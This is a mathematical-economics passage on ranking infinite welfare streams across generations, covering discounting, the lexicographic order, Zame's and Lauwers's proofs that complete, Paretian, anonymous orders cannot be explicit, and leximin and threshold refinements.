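Every generation prefers r to p, so society must too. Generation 1 has this preference because of what generation 3 gets. Both streams start with a. Deleting it from r leaves p, and deleting it from p leaves q, so stationarity implies that society prefers p to q. But every generation prefers q to p, so society must prefer q to p, which is a contradiction.

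The problem is that generation 1's preferences still count after its outcome is deleted. Bossert and Suzumura therefore delete the preferences as well, and assume that each generation cares only about its own outcome. These changes lead to the result described earlier, which singles out the chronological dictatorship.

Ferejohn and Page concluded that discounting "fails a test of fairness". In a passage that Lauwers quotes, they thought it vain to search for a fair discount rate, and proposed broader principles of equity as side conditions to rule out the grossest inequities. But their theorem does not show that discounting makes generation 1 a dictator. Discounted utility uses information about the sizes of gains and losses, which Arrow's conditions exclude. With a discount factor of 0.9, it ranks (0, 2, 0, ...) above (1, 0, 0, ...), although generation 1 prefers the latter.

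### Limited priority and absolute priority

Economists still disagree about how much less weight, if any, future benefits should get. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes two main approaches to setting a social discount rate, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. The lexicographic order gives the present far more priority than any rate in that debate. For example, it ranks (1.01, 0, 0, ...) above (1, 100, 100, ...), even though in the second stream generation 1 gives up only about 1% of its welfare and every later generation has 100 instead of 0. Discounted utility ranks the second stream higher for any discount factor above 0.01/100.01, or about 0.0001.

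With 30-year generations, a factor of 0.0001 corresponds to a discount rate of about 36% a year. Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) reports that the US government's official rate for public investment was 10% for twenty years, and argues that rates this high are indefensible. Even if we applied that rate to welfare rather than money, the gains to later generations would be worth about 600 times generation 1's loss.

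The order might still be right if the arguments for giving the present priority supported a priority this strong. Koopmans's first argument, which was mathematical, does not. In 1965 he admitted to "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations, but found that no utility function for all consumption paths could combine neutrality with his other postulates. A planner who accepts those postulates must therefore discount, but a discount factor of 0.999 satisfies them as well as one of 0.001. The postulates also include continuity, which the lexicographic order violates.

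Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, question whether the argument applies to society. Koopmans wrote his 1960 postulates for a single consumer's preferences over time, and the paper reports that Koopmans's co-author Peter Diamond thought such results should not settle how to weigh future generations. It also proposes a way to avoid the conflict. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's welfare is bounded, we can add up expected welfare. Future generations then get less weight only because they are less likely to exist. This could justify choosing (1.01, 0, 0, ...) over (1, 100, 100, ...) only if the chance of a second generation existing were below one in ten thousand.

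Koopmans's second argument, in his Nobel lecture, was that discounting merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption when providing it would require "a substantially smaller present consumption". He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin". The argument does not apply when the present sacrifice is small, as in the example above. The lexicographic order does not distinguish between small and large sacrifices.

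Arrow calculates how large the sacrifice could be. In a simple Ramsey growth model, a society that does not discount should save a share 1/θ of its income, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates put θ at 1.5 or less, so the society should save at least two thirds of its income. Arrow considers this an unacceptable burden and very tentatively suggests discounting welfare by about 1% a year. With 30-year generations, each generation's welfare then counts about 0.74 times as much as the previous one's, so all later generations together have almost three times the weight of the first.

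Lauwers objects that Arrow's argument assumes that later generations will be no poorer than the present one. If growth gives way to decline, the people whose welfare we discount may be the worst off, and Koopmans's "pity" becomes more serious. But even if we accept Arrow's argument, his method counts against the lexicographic order. He rejects a discount rate as too low if it would require more saving than anyone could credibly demand. The same test can show that a rate is too high. Few people would accept the lexicographic order's implication that a generation that inherits capital should consume all of it, unless leaving some increases its own welfare.

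Arrow's last argument is that people may give their own interests some extra weight, because, as the philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds, nobody has to comply fully with impartial morality. Each generation may therefore give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, but it should weight all later generations equally. No generation controls what its successors will do with the capital it leaves them, so saving becomes a game between generations. Arrow cites an analysis by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in which the outcome is roughly the path that a constant discount rate would produce, although no generation discounts at a constant rate. This result may predict how partly selfish generations would behave, but it does not show that the outcome is better than one in which they all saved more.

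Self-interest also cannot justify how the order ranks later generations against each other. Generation 1 gets 5 in both (5, 2, 0, c, ...) and (5, 1, 100, c, ...), so it loses nothing by choosing the second, and it will choose the second if it treats all later generations alike. The lexicographic order ranks the first higher. Generation 2 could favour itself when its turn came to choose, but it would prefer the first only if it gave its own welfare more than 100 times as much weight as generation 3's.

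## Why can no explicit, complete and Paretian order be anonymous?

The lexicographic order is biased because its rule refers to dates, but no explicit order that is complete and strongly Paretian can be finitely anonymous. Zame and Lauwers each proved this by showing that such an order would yield a set whose existence cannot be proved from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and Dependent Choice. Zame's is a set that cannot be assigned a probability, and Lauwers's is a counterexample to an infinite version of a theorem about colourings.

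### Events that rearrangement cannot affect

Suppose again that a fair coin sets each generation's welfare to 0 or 1. Some sets of streams, or of pairs of streams, have no probability. The **inner measure** of a set is the highest probability of any Borel set inside it, and the **outer measure** is the lowest probability of any Borel set containing it. If the two are equal, the set is **measurable** and their common value is its probability. Otherwise it is non-measurable.

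Zame's main tool is the **Hewitt–Savage zero–one law**, which Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage published in 1955. It applies to infinitely many independent draws from the same distribution. If a measurable event depends only on these draws, and rearranging finitely many of them never affects whether it happens, then its probability is 0 or 1. For example, if each generation is independently well off with probability 1/2, then infinitely many generations are well off with probability 1, and swapping a few generations cannot change whether this happens. The law does not apply to the event that generation 1 is well off, which has probability 1/2, because a swap can change whether it happens.

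The proof is short. Let A be an event that finite rearrangements do not affect.

1. Because A is measurable, we can approximate it as closely as we like by an event Aₙ that depends only on generations 1 to n, for some large n.
2. Exchange generations 1 to n with generations n + 1 to 2n. This does not affect A, but it turns Aₙ into an event Bₙ that depends only on generations n + 1 to 2n. So Bₙ approximates A as well as Aₙ does.
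3. Aₙ and Bₙ depend on different coin tosses, so the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities.
4. As the approximation improves, the probability that both happen approaches P(A), and the product approaches P(A) × P(A). So P(A) = P(A)², and P(A) is 0 or 1.

### Zame's proof

Suppose a social welfare order on 0–1 streams is strongly Paretian and finitely anonymous, and the set of pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y is measurable. Draw x and y independently by coin tosses.

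1. Rearrange finitely many generations in the same way in both streams. By anonymity each new stream ties with the old one, so by transitivity the ranking of the pair does not change.
2. Treat the two welfare levels of generation n, one from each stream, as a single draw. These draws are independent and have the same distribution, so by the zero–one law the probability that x is better than y is 0 or 1.
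3. We drew x and y in the same way, so the probability that y is better than x is the same. The two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and x and y tie with probability 1.
4. Some stream z therefore ties with almost every stream. If every stream tied with a random one with probability less than 1, two random streams would also tie with probability less than 1.
5. Let y′ be the stream y with generation 1's welfare flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The two streams differ only at generation 1, so strong Pareto ranks one of them strictly above the other.
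6. Flipping the result of a fair coin gives another fair coin toss, so y′ is as random as y. With probability 1, both tie with z, and by transitivity they tie with each other. This contradicts step 5.

The set of pairs is therefore non-measurable, and the order is not Borel. Zame's version applies the zero–one law twice, once to the streams ranked above a fixed stream and once to the fixed streams themselves. One application is enough if each generation's two utility levels are treated as a single draw.

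If welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, weak Pareto is enough for a contradiction. Steps 1 to 4 do not use Pareto, so some stream z again ties with almost every stream. Instead of using the flip, Zame raises every generation's welfare by a small amount. For example, some streams give generation 1 at most 1 − 1/4, generation 2 at most 1 − 1/16, generation 3 at most 1 − 1/64, and so on. A random stream meets all these limits with probability 3/4 × 15/16 × 63/64 × ..., or about 0.69. Adding 1/8 to generation 1's welfare, 1/32 to generation 2's, 1/128 to generation 3's, and so on raises nobody's welfare above 1. The raised streams also have probability 0.69, because adding a constant does not change the length of an interval.

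The original streams that tie with z have probability 0.69. Their raised versions also have probability 0.69, but none of them ties with z, because weak Pareto makes each one strictly better than the stream it came from. The two sets do not overlap, so together they would have probability 1.38, which is impossible.

### What Zame's theorems state

Solovay's models, described earlier, concern sets of real numbers, but the proof above produces a non-measurable set of pairs of streams. Zame therefore reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, ... as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1. This map preserves probabilities and is one-to-one except at the countably many numbers with two binary expansions, so a non-measurable set of pairs gives a non-measurable set of numbers.

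Zame calls a complete and transitive ranking "ethical" if it is finitely anonymous and Paretian. On streams of numbers between 0 and 1, Paretian means that it satisfies weak Pareto, and on 0–1 streams it means strong Pareto. Two theorems hold for each domain:

- **Independence.** The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and Dependent Choice neither prove nor disprove that an ethical ranking exists.
- **Non-definability.** Take any formula of set theory that may refer to one real number and to ordinals. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with the full Axiom of Choice cannot prove that the ranking it defines is ethical.

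Both proofs combine the non-measurable set with Solovay's two models, as described earlier. The other half of the independence result follows from Svensson's theorem, which gives an ethical ranking in any model where the Axiom of Choice holds.

The theorems also apply to one person's preferences over time. Zame's example is a player in an infinitely repeated game who prefers higher payoffs but does not care about the order in which any finite number of them arrive. Complete preferences of this kind are formally the same as an ethical ranking, so they cannot be written down explicitly either.

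### The error in Zame's first theorem

Zame's paper begins with a broader theorem, which is false. It states that for every anonymous strict ranking, complete or not, the set of pairs of utility sequences that the ranking leaves unranked has outer measure 1. Greinecker and Nielsen refute it with their version of Svensson's order, described earlier, which almost never produces a tie.

Two streams tie in this order only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. If x and y are independent random streams of coin tosses, any given finite rearrangement turns x into y with probability zero, because infinitely many tosses would have to match. There are only countably many finite rearrangements, so x and y tie with probability zero. The same argument applies to any Borel set of welfare levels, as long as we draw the levels from a distribution that does not put all its weight on one of them.

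One step of Zame's proof is wrong. Let L be the set of pairs in which x is better and R the set in which y is better. Zame correctly shows that L and R each have inner measure 0, meaning that neither contains a Borel set of positive probability, and concludes that their union also has inner measure 0. This would follow if L and R were measurable, but two non-measurable sets can each have inner measure 0 and together cover the whole space. In the counterexample, the union of L and R has probability 1.

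The correction to Zame, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, also shows that L has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1 in this example. With probability 1, one member of a random pair is better than the other, but the event that x is the better one has no probability, because symmetry would make that probability 1/2 and the zero–one law would make it 0 or 1.

The independence and non-definability theorems still hold, because their proofs assume for contradiction that the order is measurable, and the faulty step is valid under that assumption. Step 3 of the proof above uses the faulty step under the same assumption.

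The broad theorem also holds for measurable rankings, including incomplete ones, so every anonymous Borel rule leaves almost all pairs unranked or tied. One of Zame's examples ranks x above y if the average difference in utility, x minus y, over the first n generations eventually stays above some positive number as n grows. If coin tosses determine the utilities, this average approaches 0 with probability 1, so the rule ranks almost no pairs.

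### Lauwers's proof

Lauwers uses a theorem by Frank Ramsey, who also wrote the paper on saving. Ramsey proved that however we colour the pairs of positive integers red or blue, there is an infinite set of integers whose pairs all have the same colour. For example, if a pair is red when its sum is even and blue otherwise, every pair of even numbers is red.

We can also colour every infinite set of positive integers red or blue, instead of every pair. Many colourings still have an infinite set J whose infinite subsets all have the same colour. For example, if the red sets are those that contain 1, every infinite subset of J = {2, 3, 4, ...} is blue. If there is no such J, the collection of red sets is **non-Ramsey**, meaning that every infinite set has both a red infinite subset and a blue one. Adrian Mathias proved in 1977 that Solovay's model with Dependent Choice contains no non-Ramsey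 collection.

Lauwers colours the sets by means of a ranking of 0–1 streams. Take an infinite set S = {n₁, n₂, n₃, ...}, listed in increasing order, and think of its members as dates at which good fortune passes from one stream to another:

- In stream S₁, the well-off generations are those from n₁ up to just before n₂, from n₃ up to just before n₄, and so on.
- In stream S₂, they are those from n₂ up to just before n₃, from n₄ up to just before n₅, and so on.

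Suppose the order is complete, transitive and finitely anonymous and satisfies intermediate Pareto. A set of dates S is red if the order ranks S₂ strictly above S₁, and blue otherwise. To prove that the collection of red sets is non-Ramsey, it is enough to show that every S changes colour when certain dates are deleted from it.

**If S₂ is better than S₁**, let T be S with n₁ removed. Then T₁ is the same as S₂, and T₂ is S₁ without its first run of well-off generations. So T₂ is at most as good as S₁, which is worse than T₁. T is therefore blue, whereas S was red.

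**If S₁ is better than S₂**, we delete n₁ and every date from n₄ to some later date with an odd index, such as n₇ or n₉, leaving a set U. The stream U₂ lacks the first run of well-off generations in S₁ but gains some runs from S₂. If we delete enough dates, it gains at least as many well-off generations as it lost. A finite rearrangement can move these gains into the missing places, so by anonymity U₂ is at least as good as S₁. The stream U₁ lacks some of the runs in S₂, so it is at most as good as S₂. Therefore U₂ is better than U₁, which makes U red, whereas S is blue.

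**If S₁ and S₂ tie**, we delete n₃, n₄, n₇, n₈, n₁₁, n₁₂ and so on, and again call the remaining set T. Then infinitely many generations that were well off in S₁ are well off in T₂ instead, and nothing else changes. By intermediate Pareto, T₂ is better than S₂ and T₁ is worse than S₁, so T₂ is better than T₁. T is therefore red, whereas S was blue. Lauwers's 2009 working paper instead deletes n₂, n₃, n₆, n₇ and so on, which makes T₁ the better stream and leaves T blue. The deletion used here repairs that step.

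The table shows the case where S₁ is better, with S = {1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, ...}. Deleting 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10 leaves U = {3, 4, 12, 13, 15, ...}.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
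| U₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping generation 1 with 6 and generation 2 with 9 turns U₂ into S₁, so an anonymous order ranks the two equally. U₁ gives generations 6 and 9 less than S₂ does, so a Paretian order ranks S₂ above U₁. An order with both properties that ranks S₁ above S₂ must therefore rank U₂ above U₁.

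The proof also shows that such an order is not Borel. If it were, the collection of red sets would be Borel too, and Fred Galvin and Karel Prikry proved in 1973 that every Borel collection is Ramsey. Lauwers points out the irony that Ramsey's refusal to discount the future, combined with completeness and Pareto, leads to sets that violate the infinite version of Ramsey's own theorem.

### How the two results compare

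An impossibility theorem is stronger if it assumes a weaker Pareto principle or holds for fewer welfare levels. Fewer levels make it stronger because any order on streams of numbers between 0 and 1 also ranks the streams of only 0s and 1s. The table includes two related theorems from *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020) about sets without the Baire property, the topological kind of irregular set described earlier.

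| Theorem | Welfare levels | Pareto principle | Irregular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zame | every number from 0 to 1 | weak | non-measurable |
| Zame | 0 and 1 | strong | non-measurable |
| Lauwers | 0 and 1 | intermediate | non-Ramsey |
| Dubey and Laguzzi | 0 and 1 | intermediate | without the Baire property |
| Dubey and Laguzzi | all integers | weak | without the Baire property |

Zame's theorem is stronger than Lauwers's when welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, but weaker when it can only be 0 or 1. Lauwers notes that intermediate Pareto is the weakest of the three Pareto principles that is not trivial on 0–1 streams. So the assumption cannot be weakened to weak Pareto there, because an explicit rule satisfies weak Pareto on those streams.

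Anything that follows from a weak Pareto principle also follows from a stronger one. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) applies this to Almost Weak Pareto, which implies weak Pareto. So wherever an anonymous order satisfying weak Pareto yields a non-Ramsey set, an anonymous order satisfying Almost Weak Pareto does too.

With a little more probability theory, Zame's method also covers intermediate Pareto on 0–1 streams. Steps 1 to 4 of his proof show, without using Pareto, that some stream z ties with almost every stream. Suppose fair coin tosses determine a stream y, and each badly off generation n then has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of becoming well off. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 infinitely many generations gain, and intermediate Pareto makes the new stream strictly better than y. But the squares of the chances have a finite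 sum, so by a theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948, any event that has probability 1 for fair coin tosses also has probability 1 for the new stream. With probability 1, both streams therefore tie with z and so with each other, which contradicts the new stream being strictly better.

Dubey and Laguzzi give a topological version of Zame's argument in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*. They replace sets of probability zero with topologically negligible sets, and again flip generation 1 to reach the contradiction. The argument works under strong Pareto, but not under intermediate or weak Pareto. For those two principles, they return to Lauwers's streams S₁ and S₂ and combine them with a new kind of infinite tree.

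The same paper shows that the converse implications fail. It describes a model that contains non-measurable sets, non-Ramsey sets and sets without the Baire property, but no anonymous order on 0–1 streams that satisfies even intermediate Pareto. So these orders depend on more of the Axiom of Choice than the irregular sets do. In another model, every set of real numbers is measurable but a non-Ramsey set exists, so Zame's theorem rules out an anonymous and strongly Paretian order there but Lauwers's theorem does not.

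### How the lexicographic order avoids both contradictions

The lexicographic order is complete, transitive and strongly Paretian, so both proofs must fail for it at a step that uses anonymity. In Zame's proof this is step 1, the claim that rearranging both streams in the same way leaves their ranking unchanged. Swapping generations 1 and 2 in both streams reverses the lexicographic ranking whenever one stream has more at generation 1 and the other has more at generation 2. For random 0–1 streams this happens with probability 1/8.

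The zero–one law therefore does not apply, and the probability that x ranks above y is exactly 1/2. We can approximate this event by comparing only the first n generations, but the law's proof works only if the approximation still holds after these are exchanged with the next n. Here the exchanged comparison begins at generation n + 1, and for large n it agrees with the lexicographic ranking only about half the time.

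In Lauwers's construction, nobody is well off in either stream before generation n₁, and at n₁ only S₁ has a well-off generation. The lexicographic order therefore ranks S₁ above S₂, so every set is blue. The collection of red sets is empty, and an empty collection is Ramsey. For this order, the proof fails at the step that moves U₂'s extra well-off generations back to the start of the stream. In the table above, U₂ ties with S₁ under anonymity, but the lexicographic order ranks U₂ lower because generation 1 has 0 in U₂ and 1 in S₁.

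Discounted utility avoids Lauwers's contradiction in a similar way, although some sets can be red. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and let J be the multiples of 7. For any infinite subset S of J, the first run of well-off generations in S₁ is at least seven generations long, so it has at least 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of the total weight of all generations from n₁ onwards. This is more than half, so S₁ is better than S₂, and every infinite subset of J is blue.

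### Anonymity fails at almost every stream

Zame's theorem shows that an explicit order must violate anonymity somewhere, and a short extension of the proof shows that the violations cannot be confined to a few odd streams. For any Borel, strongly Paretian social welfare order on 0–1 streams, let E be the set of streams that tie with all their finite rearrangements.

1. For each finite rearrangement, the streams that tie with their rearranged versions form a Borel set. There are countably many finite rearrangements, so E, the overlap of these sets, is Borel.
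2. If x is in E, so is every finite rearrangement of x. Such a stream ties with x, and its own rearrangements are also rearrangements of x, so by transitivity they all tie with one another.
3. By the zero–one law, E has probability 0 or 1.
4. Suppose E has probability 1. Two random streams are then almost certainly both in E, and for such pairs the same finite rearrangement of both streams leaves the ranking unchanged. The rest of Zame's proof goes through, and flipping generation 1 gives the same contradiction.
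5. So E has probability 0.

Any complete, Paretian order that is explicit in the Borel sense, including discounted utility and the lexicographic order, therefore ranks almost every stream strictly above or below at least one of its finite rearrangements. For the lexicographic order, the only exceptions are (0, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...).

The result also holds if the coin is biased. If each generation is well off with probability 0.99, for example, the zero–one law still applies, and x and y still have the same distribution. Flipping generation 1 now changes the probabilities of events, but it still turns events of probability 1 into events of probability 1, which is enough for the contradiction. If welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, the small increases from Zame's proof replace the flip, and weak Pareto is enough.

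"Almost every" cannot become "every non-constant stream", because some explicit orders are anonymous at more streams than the lexicographic order is. For example, sort the 0–1 streams into three groups:

- **Bottom group:** streams with finitely many 1s, in which more 1s are better.
- **Middle group:** streams with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, which we rank lexicographically.
- **Top group:** streams with finitely many 0s, in which fewer 0s are better.

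This order is Borel, complete and strongly Paretian, and it ties every stream in the bottom and top groups with all its finite rearrangements. A planner who was sure that welfare would settle permanently at 0 or 1 could use it to treat all generations alike. But there are only countably many such streams, so they have probability 0, and in the middle group generation 1 still has absolute priority.

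The derivation shows that an explicit order does not treat all generations alike, but not which ones it favours. Banerjee and Dubey (2014), in *Do All Constructive Strongly Monotone Inter-Temporal Orders Exhibit Impatience?*, show that an explicit, strongly Paretian order cannot always favour later generations. They prove that if a strongly Paretian order is never impatient, meaning that it does not prefer at any stream that future utility arrive sooner, then its existence depends on some non-constructive device. An order that gives generation 2 priority over generation 1, for example, is still impatient if it also gives generation 2 priority over generation 3.

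## Can a lexicographic rule be made fairer?

Every explicit, complete and strongly Paretian order ranks almost every stream strictly above or below some finite rearrangement of it, so no repair can fully remove the lexicographic order's bias. But an order can violate anonymity without letting a tiny gain to generation 1 outweigh any loss to everyone else. Lexicographic comparison goes down two lists and stops at the first difference. The lexicographic order applies this method to welfare levels listed by date, and applying it to other lists gives milder results.

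### Sorting before comparing

**Leximin** sorts welfare levels from lowest to highest before comparing them. With only three generations, for example, it sorts (5, 1, 3) into (1, 3, 5) and (4, 2, 3) into (2, 3, 4), and it ranks the second list higher because 2 is more than 1. Asheim and Zuber trace the rule to Amartya Sen, who proposed it in 1970 as a refinement of maximin. Maximin looks only at the worst-off generation, and economists often identify it with Rawls's "difference principle".

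For any finite number of generations, leximin meets all four demands. It has a stated rule, it is complete because two sorted lists are either identical or have a first difference, and it is anonymous because sorting removes the dates. It is also strongly Paretian. If no generation has less in x than in y, each level in x's sorted list is at least as high as the level in the same position in y's. If some generation also has more in x, the sorted lists can't be identical, so x has the higher level at the first difference and is ranked above y.

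Leximin does need more information than the lexicographic order, because rescaling one generation's welfare in every stream can change who is worst off.

Sorting also helps later generations only when they are poorer. If welfare never falls from one generation to the next in either list, the lists are already sorted, and leximin ranks them as the lexicographic order does. For example, both rules rank (1, 1, 1) above (0.99, 100, 100). In a growing economy, then, leximin also rejects any saving that lowers generation 1's welfare, but because generation 1 is the poorest rather than because it comes first.

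### Streams that have no sorted form

Some infinite utility streams cannot be sorted from lowest to highest. Sorting (1, 0, 0, ...) would put the 1 after infinitely many 0s, but every place in a stream has only finitely many places before it. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) has no lowest level to put first.

Asheim and Zuber define a generation's rank as one more than the number of generations worse off than it. A stream can be sorted from worst off to best off exactly when every generation's rank is finite. In (1, 0, 0, ...), generation 1 has infinite rank because infinitely many generations are worse off. A stream of 0s and 1s can therefore be sorted only if it has finitely many 0s or is all 0s. A stream of coin tosses almost certainly can't be sorted, because it almost certainly contains infinitely many 0s and at least one 1.

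Bossert and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting only a beginning of each stream. Under their infinite leximin, x is at least as good as y if there is some generation n such that

- leximin ranks the first n levels of x at least as high as the first n levels of y, and
- every generation after n has at least as much in x as in y.

This rule ranks (4, 2, 2, ...) above (5, 1, 1, ...), because with n = 2 leximin prefers (4, 2) to (5, 1), and every later generation has 2 instead of 1. But it does not rank (1, 1, 1, ...) against (0, 2, 2, ...). For every n, leximin prefers the first n generations of the first stream, while all later generations are better off in the second. The rule also leaves almost all pairs of random streams unranked, because it can rank two streams only if one does at least as well as the other at every generation from some date onwards.

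Bossert and colleagues prove that a social welfare order satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond Equity if and only if it extends this incomplete ranking. In the proof, they fix the utility levels of all generations after n, which leaves an order on lists of n levels that satisfies the finite versions of the three conditions. Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only such order.

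A small example shows why Hammond Equity, which concerns only two generations at a time, leads to such an extreme priority for the worst off. We can get from (1, 9, 9) to (2, 3, 3) in two steps. The first raises generation 1 to 1.5 and lowers generation 2 to 3, which gives (1.5, 3, 9). The second raises generation 1 to 2 and lowers generation 3 to 3. Both steps are acceptable under Hammond Equity because in each the poorer generation gains and remains the poorer of the two. With more steps, a gain of 1 to the poorest generation can outweigh losses to any finite number of richer ones.

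Complete extensions of the infinite leximin exist. Bossert and colleagues prove this with Szpilrajn's lemma and say that they give no explicit construction. Any such extension is both strongly Paretian and anonymous, and no complete order with both properties can be constructed explicitly.

### A complete leximin that ignores some gains

Asheim and Zuber keep completeness and weaken Pareto. Their rule uses the **limit inferior** of a stream, the lowest level that welfare keeps returning to or getting arbitrarily close to, however far ahead one looks. The limit inferior is 3 for (5, 1, 3, 3, ...) and 0 for both (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...).

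If only finitely many generations have utility below the limit inferior, the rule lowers every utility above the limit inferior down to that value. If infinitely many do, the rule keeps only those generations. In both cases the resulting utilities can be sorted from lowest to highest, and the rule compares the sorted sequences lexicographically.

| Stream | Limit inferior | Sorted form |
|---|---|---|
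| (5, 1, 3, 3, ...) | 3 | (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) |
| (4, 2, 3, 3, ...) | 3 | (2, 3, 3, 3, ...) |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) |

The order is explicit and complete. It satisfies stationarity, Hammond Equity and **strong anonymity**, which extends finite anonymity to rearrangements that move infinitely many generations.

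The bottom two rows show what the rule gives up. Both streams tie with (0, 0, 0, ...), although one generation is better off in the first and infinitely many are in the second. On streams of 0s and 1s, the rule counts the 0s, so all streams with infinitely many 0s tie. Two streams of coin tosses therefore tie with probability 1. A stream in which only generations 10, 100, 1000 and so on have 0 also ties with the stream in which everyone has 0.

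Asheim and Zuber defend these ties by arguing that a generation of infinite rank is better off than infinitely many others, so someone who accepts absolute priority for the worse off has little reason to care about its gains. They concede that this defence looks weaker when the badly off generations become ever rarer, as in the last example.

The rule violates weak Pareto as well, and on the interval from 0 to 1 every strongly anonymous ranking must do so. Asheim and Zuber adapt an example of Fleurbaey and Michel's:

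- x = (1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, ...)
- y = (1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, ...)

Every generation has more in x, but both streams contain the same levels, each exactly once, so one is a rearrangement of the other and strong anonymity ranks them equally. In order of size the levels are ..., 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ..., a set ordered like the integers. The conflict requires such a set. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi construct a function that is unchanged by any rearrangement, and satisfies stationarity and weak Pareto, on every domain that contains no such set.

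Still, Asheim and Zuber's order distinguishes some streams that maximin ties. Maximin ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 2, 2, ...) equally because the lowest level in both is 1, whereas their order ranks the second stream higher. This difference can change what an economist recommends. Other researchers have claimed that, in a model of Easter Island's economy, welfare could rise for a while from some starting points without anyone falling below the initial level. If so, holding welfare constant from those points is optimal under maximin but not under Asheim and Zuber's order.

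They also derive their order, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, from conditions that do not mention this priority or include Hammond Equity. Suppose, contrary to leximin, that (1, 9, 9, ...) is at least as good as (2, 3, 3, ...). Put a 3 in front of both streams. Stationarity preserves the ranking, and anonymity lets us move the 3, so (1, 3, 9, 9, ...) is at least as good as (2, 3, 3, ...). Repeating this puts any number of 3s before the 9s. Their proof then uses a restricted form of continuity to replace all the 9s with 3s, so (1, 3, 3, ...) is at least as good as (2, 3, 3, ...). This contradicts Pareto, which they assume for streams that never fall.

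### Comparing who is stuck at each level

Leximin for finite lists can also be described by counting the generations at or below the lowest welfare level and preferring the list with fewer of them. If the counts are equal, the same comparison is made at the next level, and so on. Counting fails when both streams have infinitely many generations at or below a level. Dubey and Laguzzi replace the count with a lexicographic comparison of the sets of generations at or below that level.

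For each welfare level t in Y except the highest, if there is one, and for each generation n, the code of a stream x has the entry

B(t, n) = 1 if xₙ ≤ t, and 0 if xₙ > t.

The order compares two codes level by level, starting with the lowest, and within each level it goes through the generations in order from generation 1. At the first entry where the codes differ, the stream with 0 is better, because the generation at that entry is above the level there.

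Take Y = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and compare (5, 1, 3, 3, ...) with (4, 2, 3, 3, ...).

| Level t | Code of (5, 1, 3, 3, ...) | Code of (4, 2, 3, 3, ...) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... |
| 1 | 0, **1**, 0, 0, ... | 0, **0**, 0, 0, ... |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, ... | 0, 1, 0, 0, ... |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 0, 1, 1, 1, ... |
| 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... |

The codes first differ at level 1, where generation 2 is stuck in the first stream but not in the second, so the second stream is better. Generation 1's advantage in the first stream appears only at level 4, after level 1 has already decided the ranking. The lexicographic order compares generation 1's utilities first, 5 against 4, and so ranks the first stream higher.

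This **threshold order** is complete whenever Y is well-ordered (every non-empty set of levels has a lowest member). If two streams differ at generation n, their codes differ there at the lower of the two levels. Since Y is well-ordered, there is a lowest level at which the codes differ, and at that level there is an earliest generation at which they differ. The order is transitive for the same reason as the lexicographic order.

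The order also satisfies the two principles that matter most here:

- **Strong Pareto.** If no generation has less in x than in y, every entry of x's code is at most the corresponding entry of y's. Every difference between the codes therefore favours x, and there is at least one if some generation has more.
- **Strong Equity.** This is Hammond Equity with a strict preference. Suppose x and y differ only at generations i and j, with yⱼ > xⱼ > xᵢ > yᵢ. Below the level yᵢ the codes agree, because i and j are above those levels in both streams. At the level yᵢ, generation i is stuck in y but not in x, and j is above the level in both. So x is better.

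Strong Equity implies Hammond Equity and the Pigou–Dalton principle. The threshold order also satisfies Hammond Equity for the Future. For example, the codes of (5, 1, 1, ...) and (4, 2, 2, ...) first differ at level 1. In the first stream, every generation from the second onwards is at or below that level, while in the second stream no generation is.

The threshold order also keeps the stationarity and independence of the lexicographic order, because generations at which two streams agree add no differences to the codes. Yet it is not a dictatorship of the present. On the scale from 0 to 5, it ranks (4, 2, 2, ...) above (5, 1, 1, ...), but giving 0 to everyone after some date in the first stream reverses the ranking, however late that date is.

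### What remains of the bias

Under the threshold order, generation 1 can no longer veto transfers but still has priority within each level. On a utility scale from 0 to 100, the order ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 100, 100, ...), because generation 1 is the first generation at which the two sequences differ at level 0.

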